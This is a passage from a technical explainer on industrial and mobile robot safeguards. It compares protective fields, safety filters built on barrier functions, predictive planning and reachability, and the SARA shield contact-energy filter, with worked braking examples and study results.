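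The 11% figure depends on optimistic settings. The calculation assumes that the arms stop within 0.01 seconds, which from 0.25 metres per second would take a deceleration of 25 metres per second squared, more than seven times the value in the worked example. With the example's stopping time of 0.075 seconds, each sphere's radius would grow by 13 centimetres, and the robot would probably stop more often. The replay also cannot show how workers would have behaved around a robot that moved differently. Neuromeka presents the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

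The Fraunhofer and Neuromeka percentages have different baselines. Bajrami and colleagues measured a gain over a cell that already had a protective field, while Kim and colleagues estimated a loss compared with having no safeguard.

### What a scanner can miss

A separation formula depends on an accurate measurement of the person's position, and a scanner that sweeps a single plane detects only a small part of the body. The scanners in the American test were 0.4 metres above the floor, so they could detect a worker's legs but not an arm stretched out towards the robot. This is one reason for the large allowance around each person. The plane can also pass above someone's feet. MiR warns that its fields don't account for feet and that the robot may drive over them, so it tells people in the area to wear safety shoes. MiR's personnel detection responds to obstacles wider than about 70 millimetres.

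Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues list further difficulties with mobile machines in *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*. Uneven ground makes the sensors and their detection zone sway. A person who is lying down or leaning against a wall is hard to detect. A load may stick out beyond the outline the engineer used to draw the field.

One person can also hide another from the scanners. Szabo and colleagues extended their software to map the areas hidden from both scanners, but they had not yet passed this information to the part that stopped the robot. The software also recorded fixed objects, such as conveyor legs, at the start and ignored those places from then on. The researchers found that if someone moved such an object without repeating the recording, a person could enter undetected through the space where it had stood.

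Some materials make a laser scanner's measurements unreliable. Clear glass lets most of the laser pulse through, so the scanner may measure the wall behind a glass door and miss the door. A polished surface can deflect the pulse away from the scanner or onto another object, which then appears to be in the wrong place. Dirt and water weaken the light on its way out and back.

Manufacturers allow for ordinary measurement errors by specifying an extra distance that users must add to the field. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), from the German accident insurers' association, reports on a study of scanners on transport vehicles, including trucks in narrow warehouse aisles. Users often ignored these instructions or had a poor understanding of how the scanners worked.

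A field drawn without the extra distance has an unprotected strip along its edge, where the scanner may not detect a person in time. If the field is drawn too close to a wall or rack, measurement errors occasionally make the scanner detect that object as an intruder, and the machine stops for no apparent reason.

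## How a safety filter decides when to override the controller

A safety filter tests each command to see whether the robot could still avoid harm after carrying it out, whereas a protective field reacts to anything inside its zone.

### Monitor, backup controller and intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues divide safety filters into three parts. A monitor checks the proposed command, a backup controller supplies a fallback such as full braking, and an intervention rule determines what reaches the drives when a command fails the check. The rule may substitute the backup controller's command or search for the safe command closest to the original.

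Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a wall and has a backup controller that applies full braking. In every control cycle, the monitor predicts the robot's position and speed one cycle ahead if the robot follows the nominal controller's command. It then calculates whether full braking from that predicted state would stop the robot short of the wall. If so, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, the robot brakes immediately.

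The backup controller affects which commands the filter allows even when the backup never runs, because the monitor passes only commands that leave enough room to use it. A filter whose backup brakes gently has to intervene earlier than one whose backup can brake hard.

### Safe sets, and why a spare plan is enough

A robot's state is the list of numbers needed to predict its motion, such as its position and speed. A set of states *S* is a safe set if it meets two conditions:

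1. No state in *S* is harmful in itself.
2. From every state in *S*, the actuators can produce some command that keeps the robot in *S*, whatever disturbance occurs within the stated limits.

Control theorists call the second condition controlled invariance. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a motor at the base of a 1-metre rod that balances a 2-kilogram weight on top. The rod may lean up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) from upright, and the motor can exert at most 3 newton-metres of torque. Gravity pulls the rod over with about 20 × sin(*θ*) newton-metres at a lean of *θ*, so the motor can't hold a stationary rod that leans more than about 0.15 radians. A rod at rest at 0.2 radians is within the permitted range, but it will fall past the limit whatever the motor does.

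A robot usually has many safe sets. One contains every collision-free state in which the robot is stationary, but a filter that confined the robot to this set would never let it move. The largest safe set contains every state from which the robot can avoid harm, and a filter that uses it intervenes least.

The argument that a filter keeps the robot safe is a proof by induction. Assume that the robot starts in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. One of two things then happens in each cycle:

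- **The monitor approves the command.** It does so only if the backup controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards, so that option remains open.
- **The monitor rejects the command.** The filter applies the backup controller's command instead. This takes the robot one step along a course that was already safe, and the rest of that course is still available.

Either way, the robot ends the cycle in a state from which the backup controller works. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. The robot might run for years without using its backup controller.

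The proof holds for any nominal controller, as long as the robot starts in a safe state, its measurements are accurate, the model's errors stay within the stated limits, and the computer finishes each check on time.

### Switching at the edge of the safe set

The simplest design passes the nominal command *unom* until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, and then switches to the backup command *uback*:

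*u* = *unom* inside *S*

*u* = *uback* at the edge of *S*

In an example from Hess and colleagues, a robot is 8 metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 6 metres per second. The robot can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The nominal controller doesn't react to the obstacle and commands a constant speed.

A robot that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The largest safe set therefore contains every state in which the distance *d* to the obstacle is at least that long:

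*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*) = 6² / (2 × 5) = 3.6 m

The filter lets the robot drive on for 4.4 metres, which takes 0.73 seconds. When the robot is 3.6 metres from the obstacle, the filter switches to full braking, and the robot comes to rest 1.2 seconds later, just at the obstacle. A real design would brake earlier to leave a margin.

Each check takes very little computation, since the filter only compares a distance with a number. Finding a good safe set for a more complicated machine is difficult, so engineers often settle for a small set with a simple formula. For the balancing rod, Wabersich and colleagues used an ellipse of states around the upright position, within which a standard balancing controller provably works. The filter kept the rod safe, but the ellipse covered only a small part of the permitted range, and the motor's torque jumped back and forth at the edge of the ellipse.

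### Control barrier functions: earlier and gentler braking

A control barrier function *h* measures how far inside the safe set the robot is. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. A filter based on it limits how fast *h* may fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The filter therefore lets *h* fall quickly when the robot is deep inside the set but prevents it from falling at the edge.

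Many commands may satisfy this condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the nominal command. In each cycle it solves:

minimise ½ ‖*u* − *unom*‖²

subject to: rate of change of *h* under *u* ≥ −*α*(*h*), and *u* within the actuators' limits

If the command enters the robot's equations of motion linearly, as motor torques do for a robot arm, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

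In the braking example, Hess and colleagues set *h* to the spare distance, which is what would remain between robot and obstacle after a full-braking stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*a*)

They choose *α*(*h*) = 2*h*. While the robot drives at a constant 6 metres per second, its stopping distance stays at 3.6 metres, so the spare distance shrinks by 6 metres per second. The filter permits it to shrink by 2*h* per second. At the start, *h* is 4.4 metres and the permitted rate is 8.8 metres per second, so the command passes. The limit takes effect when 2*h* = 6, or *h* = 3 metres. The robot is then this far from the obstacle:

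*d* = 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6 m

From there the filter applies the least braking that satisfies the condition. In metres and seconds, the required deceleration is 5 + *v* − 10*d*/*v*. It is zero at 6.6 metres and rises smoothly to a peak of about 4.0 metres per second squared, which is less than the robot's full braking power. It then decreases as the robot slowly approaches the obstacle.

An engineer can change where braking starts by changing *α*. Braking starts at 5.1 metres with *α*(*h*) = 4*h* and at 9.6 metres with *α*(*h*) = *h*. The second setting gives a gentler approach, but the filter intervenes earlier, so a robot 8 metres away would have to brake at once. The filter also doesn't account for what the nominal controller will do next. If that controller would have braked on its own at 5 metres, the filter's braking at 6.6 metres was unnecessary.

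Finding a valid *h* is harder. For a single vehicle moving in a straight line, it follows from school physics, but Wabersich and colleagues say that finding a general method that works under actuator limits is an open research question. The function they chose for the balancing rod removed the jumps in torque, but its safe set was notably smaller than the largest possible.

### Predictive filters: a new escape plan every cycle

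A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for a large safe set. It needs only a small one, called the terminal set, such as the states in which the robot is standing still clear of obstacles. In every cycle, it searches for a sequence of *N* commands that begins as close as possible to the nominal command and ends in the terminal set:

minimise ‖*u*₀ − *unom*‖

subject to: every predicted state follows from the model and is harmless, every command is within the actuators' limits, and the last state is in the terminal set

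The robot carries out only the first command, *u*₀, and the filter then makes a new plan. If a safe plan can start with the nominal command, the filter passes that command to the robot unchanged.

Suppose the filter found a valid plan in the last cycle and the robot has carried out the first step. The remaining steps still lead to the terminal set, and one more command can keep the robot there because the terminal set is safe. Adding that command to the remaining steps gives a valid plan of the same length for the present cycle. By induction, a filter that finds a plan at the start can find one in every later cycle, as long as the model is exact.

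Hess and colleagues give the filter in the braking example 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, so it looks 1.5 seconds ahead. Each plan must end with the robot at rest. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds removes at most this much speed:

30 × 0.05 s × 5 m/s² = 7.5 m/s

This effectively limits the robot's speed. At 8 metres per second, the filter would find no valid plan even if the obstacle were 100 metres away. At 6 metres per second, stopping takes 1.2 seconds and fits within the horizon, so the robot can drive on almost as long as with the switching filter. It covers 0.3 metres per step and needs 3.6 metres to stop. The filter intervenes 3.8 metres from the obstacle, because one more step at full speed would leave only 3.5 metres.

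Doubling the number of steps would raise the speed limit to 15 metres per second, but the filter would have to compute 60 commands each cycle instead of 30. For the balancing rod, Wabersich and colleagues found that looking 20 steps ahead gave a large safe set and smooth torques, but needed orders of magnitude more computation during operation than their other filters.

Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation because it skips the search. In each cycle, it runs one simulation, in which the robot follows the nominal command for one step and then switches to a fixed backup controller. It rejects the command if the simulated robot does not end up in the terminal set. This variant is more restrictive because it considers only one backup. If that backup is braking, a robot that could swerve around an obstacle still has to brake.

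### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest safe set, which a filter can then use. It treats safety as a game. One player chooses the robot's commands to stay away from harm, while the other chooses the worst disturbances the model permits. The method calculates a value *V* for every state, which is the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if both play perfectly:

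*V*(*x*) = the smaller of *g*(*x*) and max over *u*, min over *d*, of *V*(next state)

*g*(*x*) is the current margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and *d* now stands for the disturbance. A large future margin can't make up for a collision now, so the formula takes the smaller of the current and future margins. A computer starts with *V* = *g* everywhere and works backwards in time until the values stop changing. The states where *V* is zero or more make up the largest safe set. The backup controller chooses the command that maximises *V*.

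Most of this computation happens before the robot starts. For the balancing rod, Wabersich and colleagues calculated *V* on a grid of 101 by 201 states, which took roughly a minute on an ordinary laptop. During operation, the filter only looks up the value for the current state. It intervened less often than the switching filter with the elliptical set because its safe set was larger.

A filter that switches at the edge of this set still brakes abruptly. Engineers can avoid this by using *V* as the barrier function, which Hsu and colleagues note is valid wherever *V* is smooth enough. The braking example combines a barrier function with the largest safe set, because its barrier function reaches zero exactly at the edge of that set.

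| Design | Inputs in each cycle | Output | Work beforehand | Work in each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching filter | State and nominal command | Nominal or backup command | Find a safe set and a backup controller | A comparison |
| Barrier filter | State and nominal command | Closest command that satisfies the barrier condition | Find a valid *h* | A small quadratic program |
| Predictive filter | State, nominal command and constraints along the path | First command of a safe plan | Find a small terminal set | A search over a whole sequence of commands |
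| Switching filter with a Hamilton-Jacobi set | State and nominal command | Nominal command or the one that maximises *V* | Calculate *V* for every state on a grid | A look-up |

Wabersich and colleagues also compared their filters with an ideal one that knew every future command. For the first six seconds, the nominal controller's commands would have tipped the rod over. The ideal filter overrode them for only about the first two seconds, by which time it had moved the rod to a position from which every later command was safe. The practical filters kept correcting commands as they came, and they differed much less from one another than from the ideal filter. A better algorithm can therefore recover only part of the lost performance, because recovering the rest would require information about the nominal controller's future commands.

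### A protective field as a simple switching filter

Hsu and colleagues study a robot that explores an unmapped building. Its filter allows a command only if the robot could still brake to a halt afterwards within space that its sensors have found to be free. Otherwise, the robot brakes. They prove that the robot never hits anything, provided that it starts at rest in free space, its surroundings do not move and its sensors never mistake an obstacle for free space.

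A protective field on a mobile robot works in nearly the same way but uses less information. The scanner is the monitor, the stop is the backup controller and the intervention rule is a switch. If the field is at least as long as the robot's stopping distance, the robot can still stop in time while the field is empty. People move, so the field also needs an allowance for their approach, and the separation formulas provide that allowance.

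If its scanner and controller took 0.1 seconds to react, the robot in the braking example would need a field of at least 4.2 metres, with 0.6 metres for the delay and 3.6 for braking. If the field stays that long when the robot slows to 2 metres per second, the robot will halt for anything within 4.2 metres, even though it now needs only 0.6 metres to stop. Its safe set therefore leaves out many states that are safe.

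Engineers can enlarge that set by using more information, as they do with fields that change with speed and steering. If the robot also checks the nominal command, it can keep moving when the command would take it away from the obstacle, whereas a plain field would stop it whichever way it was heading. If the backup controller can steer as well as brake, the robot may not have to stop. At some point as these capabilities are added, engineers start to call the device a safety filter, though the reasoning behind it is the same.

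The same scheme covers the rules for resuming work. Hobbs and colleagues call a filter latched if its backup controller keeps control until a separate release condition is met, and unlatched if the nominal controller takes over as soon as the robot is back in the safe set. A mobile robot that waits for its field to stay clear for two seconds before moving again has a latched filter with a short, automatic release. An emergency stop is also latched, but its monitor is a person. The induction argument doesn't cover emergency stops, because nothing guarantees that the person will press the button while there is still room to stop.

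Compared with a stop, a filter that adjusts commands has more ways to fail: in its model, its mathematics or its timing.

### When no command satisfies the filter

A barrier filter can reach a state in which no available command meets its condition. The quadratic program is then infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

This usually happens because the chosen safe set was not really safe. Suppose an engineer overlooks braking distance and sets the filter to keep the robot's speed, in metres per second, below twice its distance from the obstacle in metres. At 6 metres per second, this rule has no effect until the robot is 3 metres away. The robot would then have to slow down at 12 metres per second squared to stay within the limit, but its brakes can deliver only 5. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the obstacle at about 2.4 metres per second.

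Using distance alone as *h* fails in a different way. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the acceleration command then drops out of the barrier condition. How fast the distance shrinks depends on the current speed, which no command can change instantly, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

Software should at least recognise when no safe command exists. General-purpose solvers stop when they meet numerical criteria, and a failure may mean that no safe command exists or that the solver didn't find one. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for filters with a single barrier condition. It adds up the most that each actuator could contribute towards meeting the condition. If the total falls short, no command can meet it. They caution that passing the test now doesn't mean the robot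 will pass it later. In the example above, the robot would pass the test until it was already too close to stop.

When no command meets the safety condition, the filter must still send one to the drives. One common method is to let the filter break the condition slightly at a heavy penalty, so that it always returns a command. Wabersich and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the robot will return to the safe set. A predictive filter can do better by continuing with the last valid plan it found.

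### When the model is wrong

The 3.6-metre braking point is calculated for a robot that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet floor where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4.5 metres to stop. The switching filter still starts braking 3.6 metres from the obstacle, so the robot hits it at 2.7 metres per second.

The barrier filter in the same example would still stop the robot, because it starts braking at 6.6 metres and needs a deceleration of barely more than 4 metres per second squared. This is only by luck, because with *α*(*h*) = 10*h* the filter would start braking at 4.2 metres, which is too late on the wet floor.

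The dependable remedy is to design for the weakest braking the robot might have. Robust barrier functions do this by requiring commands to satisfy the condition under every disturbance within a stated limit. With a limit of 4 metres per second squared, the switching filter would brake at 4.5 metres whether the floor was wet or dry. In *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, Cosner (2025) found that such methods keep their guarantees but often make robots so cautious that they perform worse. He also warns that the standard theory's assumptions, including a perfectly known model and state, rarely hold in practice and can create false confidence.

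Predictive filters are more affected by model errors because the errors build up over the length of the plan. Planning further ahead enlarges the safe set in theory but makes the end of each plan less reliable.

### When the answer comes too late

A robot moving at 6 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in a 0.05-second cycle. If the switching filter's command to brake arrives one cycle late, the robot starts braking 3.3 metres from the obstacle instead of 3.6, and hits it at 1.7 metres per second. Engineers can allow for this by adding one cycle's travel to the stopping distance, but only if they know the longest possible delay.

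The computing time of many solvers isn't known in advance, because they repeat their calculations until the result is accurate enough. The algorithm by Autenrieb and colleagues needs at most as many passes as there are actuators, provided that the nominal command is itself within the actuators' limits. They stress that a limit on the number of steps doesn't by itself set a limit in milliseconds, which also depends on the processor and the compiled program. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters for machines whose equations are not linear in the command lead to a more difficult class of optimisation problems, for which a worst-case time is hard to guarantee.

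Rounding errors can also make a command near a limit appear to satisfy the barrier condition when it narrowly violates it. Autenrieb and colleagues check each result separately, using arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. The check either verifies the command, proves that no command can meet the constraints, or leaves the case unresolved. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in an unresolved case, and the obvious choice is to apply the backup controller.

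A predictive filter can miss a collision even when it finishes on time. It checks its plan only at separate moments, and a robot travelling at 6 metres per second moves 30 centimetres from one to the next, so a thin post could fit between two checked positions. Shorter steps reduce the gap but require more computation. Hobbs and colleagues mention another solution, tightening the constraints enough to cover whatever could happen between the checked points.

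### Chattering

If a learned policy keeps steering the robot towards an obstacle, a switching filter brakes, returns control, and has to brake again moments later. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out actuators and shakes whatever the robot is carrying. Designers can keep the backup controller in charge for a minimum time after each switch. A longer minimum reduces chattering, but the robot gets less work done.

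Barrier filters should avoid chattering because their corrections grow gradually, and Hess and colleagues present this as one of the filters' main advantages. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* notes that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations in the measured state can repeatedly switch the barrier condition on and off, which also causes chattering. Both accounts can be right, because the braking example assumes perfect measurements and a real robot's speed reading is never perfectly steady.

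### Robots with too many joints

The grid for the balancing rod had only about 20,000 points because the rod has two state variables, its angle and its rate of turn. Each additional variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 values for each variable, six variables give a trillion points. Even if each point took no longer to calculate than one for the rod, the same laptop would need nearly a century. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at about six variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting the position of a person or an obstacle.

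Mobile robots face a related problem, since the safe set changes with every new arrangement of obstacles and the calculation is too slow to repeat while driving. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks in advance to estimate the result from sensor data. The network estimates a correction for the robot's motion, which can't be negative, and the software subtracts it from the measured distance to the obstacle to get the safety value. The software therefore can't mark a detected obstacle as safe to drive into, even if the estimate is badly wrong, but it can still misjudge how much room the robot needs. In the braking example, the correction should be 3.6 metres, and a network that estimated 2 metres would let the robot drive on too long.

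Derajić's methods handle up to 13 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80. A filter trained with Feng's method also kept a small physical race car from colliding, and in further tests it worked on tracks it had not been trained on.

These results make filters possible for many more robots, but Hsu and colleagues point out that a filter that relies on a learned value function has no safety guarantee, because the network may be wrong in states that nobody tested. They describe a way to restore the guarantee, in which the network only proposes a backup manoeuvre and the monitor simulates it in every cycle, including the effects of bounded disturbances. The filter lets a command through only if the simulated robot ends up in a small set of states that engineers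 have already proved safe. A poor network then makes the robot brake more often than it needs to, but it cannot make an unsafe command pass as long as the simulation's model and limits are correct.

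## How each design handles unpredictable people and surroundings

Every safeguard described so far works only while people and objects stay within certain limits. An engineer writes those limits into a safety filter's model, but an emergency stop also has limits, which nobody writes down. Even if every component works as specified, a robot can hurt someone who moves faster than the design allows for or stands where no sensor can detect them.

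### What each design assumes

| Design | Assumption about people | Assumption about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Somebody is watching, recognises the danger and can reach the button in time | The danger develops slowly enough for a human reaction, and stopping the robot removes it |
| Protective field | Nobody approaches faster than the design speed, usually 1.6 metres per second for walking | The sensor detects every body that enters, and the danger comes from the robot's own movement |
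| Safety filter | People stay within stated limits on speed and direction | The model includes every object that matters, in nearly the right place, and predicts correctly how things will move |

An engineer can measure how long a robot takes to stop, but can't predict whether a worker will be looking at it at the right moment. A safety filter has the most assumptions that can fail, because it usually assumes a walking speed, as a protective field does, and also relies on a model of the surroundings.

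### Four difficult cases

Suppose a worker trips and falls towards a robot arm at 3 metres per second, almost twice the usual design speed. In the earlier example of separation monitoring, an arm moving at 1 metre per second starts to react when the worker is 1.09 metres away and needs 0.4 seconds to stop. If the worker's reach and the measurement errors have used up the margins, they collide after about 0.23 seconds, with the arm still moving at nearly 0.6 metres per second. The collision is milder because braking has by then removed about two-thirds of the arm's kinetic energy.

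A filter that assumes the same walking speed does little better. An emergency stop probably does nothing, because surprised people take about half a second to press even a button within reach. Designing for 3 metres per second would raise the required separation to 1.65 metres, but the robot would then stop for many people who were only walking past. No safeguard covers the extreme case of a person running into a robot that is already standing still, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) raise in their review of contact limits in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

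A scanner can't detect a person behind a rack, and a filter can't calculate where an undetected person might go. A colleague on the far side might see the person and press the button, but only by luck. A field or a filter can allow for this by treating the edge of the hidden area as if someone were standing there. With the figures above, a robot passing 0.6 metres from the end of a rack would have to slow to about 0.38 metres per second in case someone stepped out. In a warehouse full of racks, it would move slowly for most of the day.

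A part that slips from a gripper 1 metre above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds, which is less time than a surprised person needs to press a stop button. Stopping the robot wouldn't help anyway, because no command to the arm can change where a falling part lands. A protective field helps only if it has already kept people out of the area underneath. A filter can make a drop less likely if its rules cover the load, for example by limiting how far the gripper may tilt.

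The last case is a hazard that nobody listed, such as an arm that hooks a loose air hose and starts to pull a shelf over. The emergency stop is meant for such surprises, although a filter may catch this one if it has a general limit, such as one on contact force. A protective field does better when the hazard is an unexpected visitor, because it stops the robot for any child, dog or forklift truck that its scanner detects, without having to recognise what it is.

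### How SARA shield allows for contact

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a filter for robot arms called SARA shield. It allows for people who change direction at any moment, and it permits contact as long as the arm has too little energy to injure anyone. The filter repeats these steps in every control cycle:

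1. It turns the nominal controller's command into an intended trajectory one cycle long. To this it adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
2. It calculates the reachable set of each part of the person's body. This is everywhere the part could be before the arm has stopped, if it moved at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction. The set includes allowances for errors and delays in measuring the person's position.
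3. It calculates the space that each link of the arm could occupy over the same period. If this space overlaps none of the body's reachable sets, no contact is possible and the plan passes.
4. If there is an overlap, the filter checks whether the arm could clamp the body part against a table or wall, or between two of its own links. Where it can rule out clamping, it classes the contact as free, meaning that the body part can move away.
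5. It compares the link's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape. If every possible contact is within its limit, the arm carries out the intended trajectory. Otherwise, it follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

The safety argument is the same induction as for other filters, because the arm always has a verified way to stop. The reachable sets grow quickly with braking time. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could by then be anywhere within 48 centimetres of its current position. The calculation takes only 0.41 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, and the real robot in the study ran 167 control cycles a second.

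The filter can rule out clamping if the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the table. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because one end of a rotating link can move away from the table while the other end swings towards it. If two hands might be on top of each other, the filter uses their combined thickness.

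### Why clamping lowers the limit

A free arm recoils when a robot hits it, so its tissue absorbs less of the energy. Zanella and colleagues derive the effect from a simple model in which two masses collide with a spring between them. The spring represents the tissue, and the highest permissible impact speed is:

*v* = (*F* / √*k*) × √(1/*mR* + 1/*mH*)

*F* is the force the body part can tolerate, *k* is the stiffness of the tissue, and *mR* and *mH* are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. A clamped body part can't recoil, so it behaves as if *mH* were infinite and the last term disappears. If the robot's effective mass is 4.26 kilograms and the forearm's is 2 kilograms, the speed limit is 1.8 times as high for a free contact as for a clamped one. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, the source of the standard contact limits, doesn't explicitly include the clamped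 case in this formula.

Sharp tools widen the difference. Thumm and colleagues cite collision experiments in which serious skin injuries occurred only at 5 to 20 times the speed when the hand was free to move. They use these energy limits, in joules:

| Shape of the robot part | Hand, clamped | Hand, free | Face, clamped | Face, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
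| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms and a sharp edge could touch a free hand at about 0.42 metres per second, but it would have to slow to 0.10 metres per second if it might clamp the hand. At 0.25 metres per second, which the robot standard treats as safe for contact in one of its modes, the same arm carries 0.13 joules, more than six times the limit for clamping a hand with an edge. For comparison, a 2-kilogram part dropped from 1 metre lands with about 20 joules.

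Surprisingly, the table's energy limit for hitting a free hand is four times as high for a wedge as for a blunt part. The blunt limits come from the robot standard, which bases them on the onset of pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. Those experiments used animal dew claws, which Thumm and colleagues assume are similar to human skin. A contact within the wedge limit might therefore hurt without damaging the skin.

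### How much work the robot got done

To compare SARA shield with other safeguards, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table within reach of a motionless robot arm. The tasks included stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling parts. Each person spent three minutes on each task, giving 30 trials. The researchers then replayed these movements in a simulation where the arm moved objects back and forth across the table, and measured how much of its trajectory the arm completed compared with an arm that had no safeguard.

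| Safeguard | Share of the unshielded trajectory completed, with a blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Fixed zone: stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Speed limit of 0.25 m/s at all times | 38.5% |
| Dynamic separation monitoring: stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Speed limit of 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Energy limit that assumes the person is standing still | 83.4% |
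| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Dynamic separation monitoring uses the same kind of reachable sets as SARA shield but doesn't allow contact with a moving arm. Allowing low-energy contact therefore accounts for about 23 points of the improvement, and distinguishing free contact from clamping accounts for another 10. SARA shield did almost as well with sharp tools, at 92.5%.

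The last 10 points are hard to explain for a blunt tool, since its energy limits are the same for both types of contact. The filter treats body parts that are close together as one and, if it can't rule out clamping, applies the lowest limit among them. A hand near the face would then get the limit for the face, which may explain the 10 points.

The researchers also tested the two main methods on a real arm, with a user doing the same tasks beside it. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the unshielded trajectory and dynamic separation monitoring completed 55.9%. These figures are close to the simulated ones, which reduces the concern that people may behave differently around a moving robot. Some concern remains because the main comparison used data from people who worked beside a stationary robot and had no reason to flinch, wait or reach around it.

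The tasks also favored SARA shield. People had to work within the robot's reach for the whole trial, so a safeguard that stops the robot whenever someone is near had little chance of scoring well. In a cell that workers enter twice an hour, a robot with a fixed zone would complete nearly all of its trajectory, and SARA shield would have almost no advantage. SARA shield also lets the arm touch people often, as long as the contact is gentle, and some workers might not accept that even if it never injures them.

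To check the energy limits, the researchers drove the arm into a certified force gauge, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm hit a pendulum, and the energy transferred was always below the set maximum. The researchers entered the body part's position by hand for the collision tests, so the results support the energy calculation but not the tracking of a moving person. SARA shield limits only the initial impact. If the arm keeps pressing against someone, a separate reaction is needed to release them. The test robot used a force sensor for this and responded within 100 milliseconds.

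### People who don't fit the limits

SARA shield assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, a limit taken from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so its guarantee doesn't cover the falling worker. It also assumes that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, and therefore that the person and the robot never approach each other faster than the robot's own speed. Thumm and colleagues point out that most methods of power and force limiting share this assumption. If someone walks at 1.6 metres per second into an arm approaching at 0.25, the closing speed is 1.85 metres per second, and the impact energy is about 55 times what the arm's speed alone would produce. Most of that energy comes from the person's own movement, and walking into a shelf could hurt them just as easily.

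To check whether a gap is wide enough to prevent clamping, the filter uses body dimensions that 95% of people don't exceed, so someone has to tell the system when a larger person works beside it.

A bigger problem is that the contact limits may not suit everyone. According to Zanella and colleagues, the pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066 come largely from tests on 100 healthy adults, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the body. The specification then allows at least twice as much force for brief impacts. The thresholds therefore give little information about children or frail people, and a robot that meets every limit in a factory could still hurt a toddler at home. According to the specification, revisions are expected as new data arrive.

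The surroundings also have to match the model. The check for clamping needs a map of every fixed object the arm could trap somebody against. If a worker parks a heavy trolley beside the arm and nobody updates the map, the filter may class a contact as free when the trolley is behind the worker's hand. It would then let a sharp tool move about four times as fast as it should.

In these experiments, a motion-tracking system measured people's positions. Thumm and colleagues say that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it if their errors and delays have known bounds. As with a scanner, a longer delay means a larger zone, so a slower camera makes the robot more cautious even if its measurements are always correct.

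### Small errors in a nearly perfect model

Many robots have only ordinary cameras and run vision-language-action models, learned policies that turn images and a written instruction into movements. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested how accurate a filter's world model, the software that predicts what will happen after a given command, has to be for such a policy. All the tests were simulated, and none involved people. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot moved an object it should have left alone by more than 5 millimetres, pressed with more than 200 newtons or tilted a carried object too far.

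The filter began with the best possible world model, an exact copy of the simulator. The policy proposed half a second of movement at a time, and the filter ran each proposal in the copy. If the copy predicted a violation, the filter tried 15 other proposals from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none was safe, it also tried lifting the gripper, either straight up or up and away from the nearest object.

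The share of safe episodes rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. It rose from 70.5% to 94.0% in one combination but from 40.4% to only 63.4% in another, where more than a third of the episodes remained unsafe even with exact predictions. One likely reason is that the filter could allow a movement after which harm was unavoidable, because it checked only half a second ahead and, unlike the predictive filters described earlier, didn't require a plan to end in a safe set.

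Bolla then shifted the objects' positions slightly before each prediction. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Some of this loss came from how the filter counted violations. It couldn't flag a real push if an error had already made the object appear to have moved more than 5 millimetres. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

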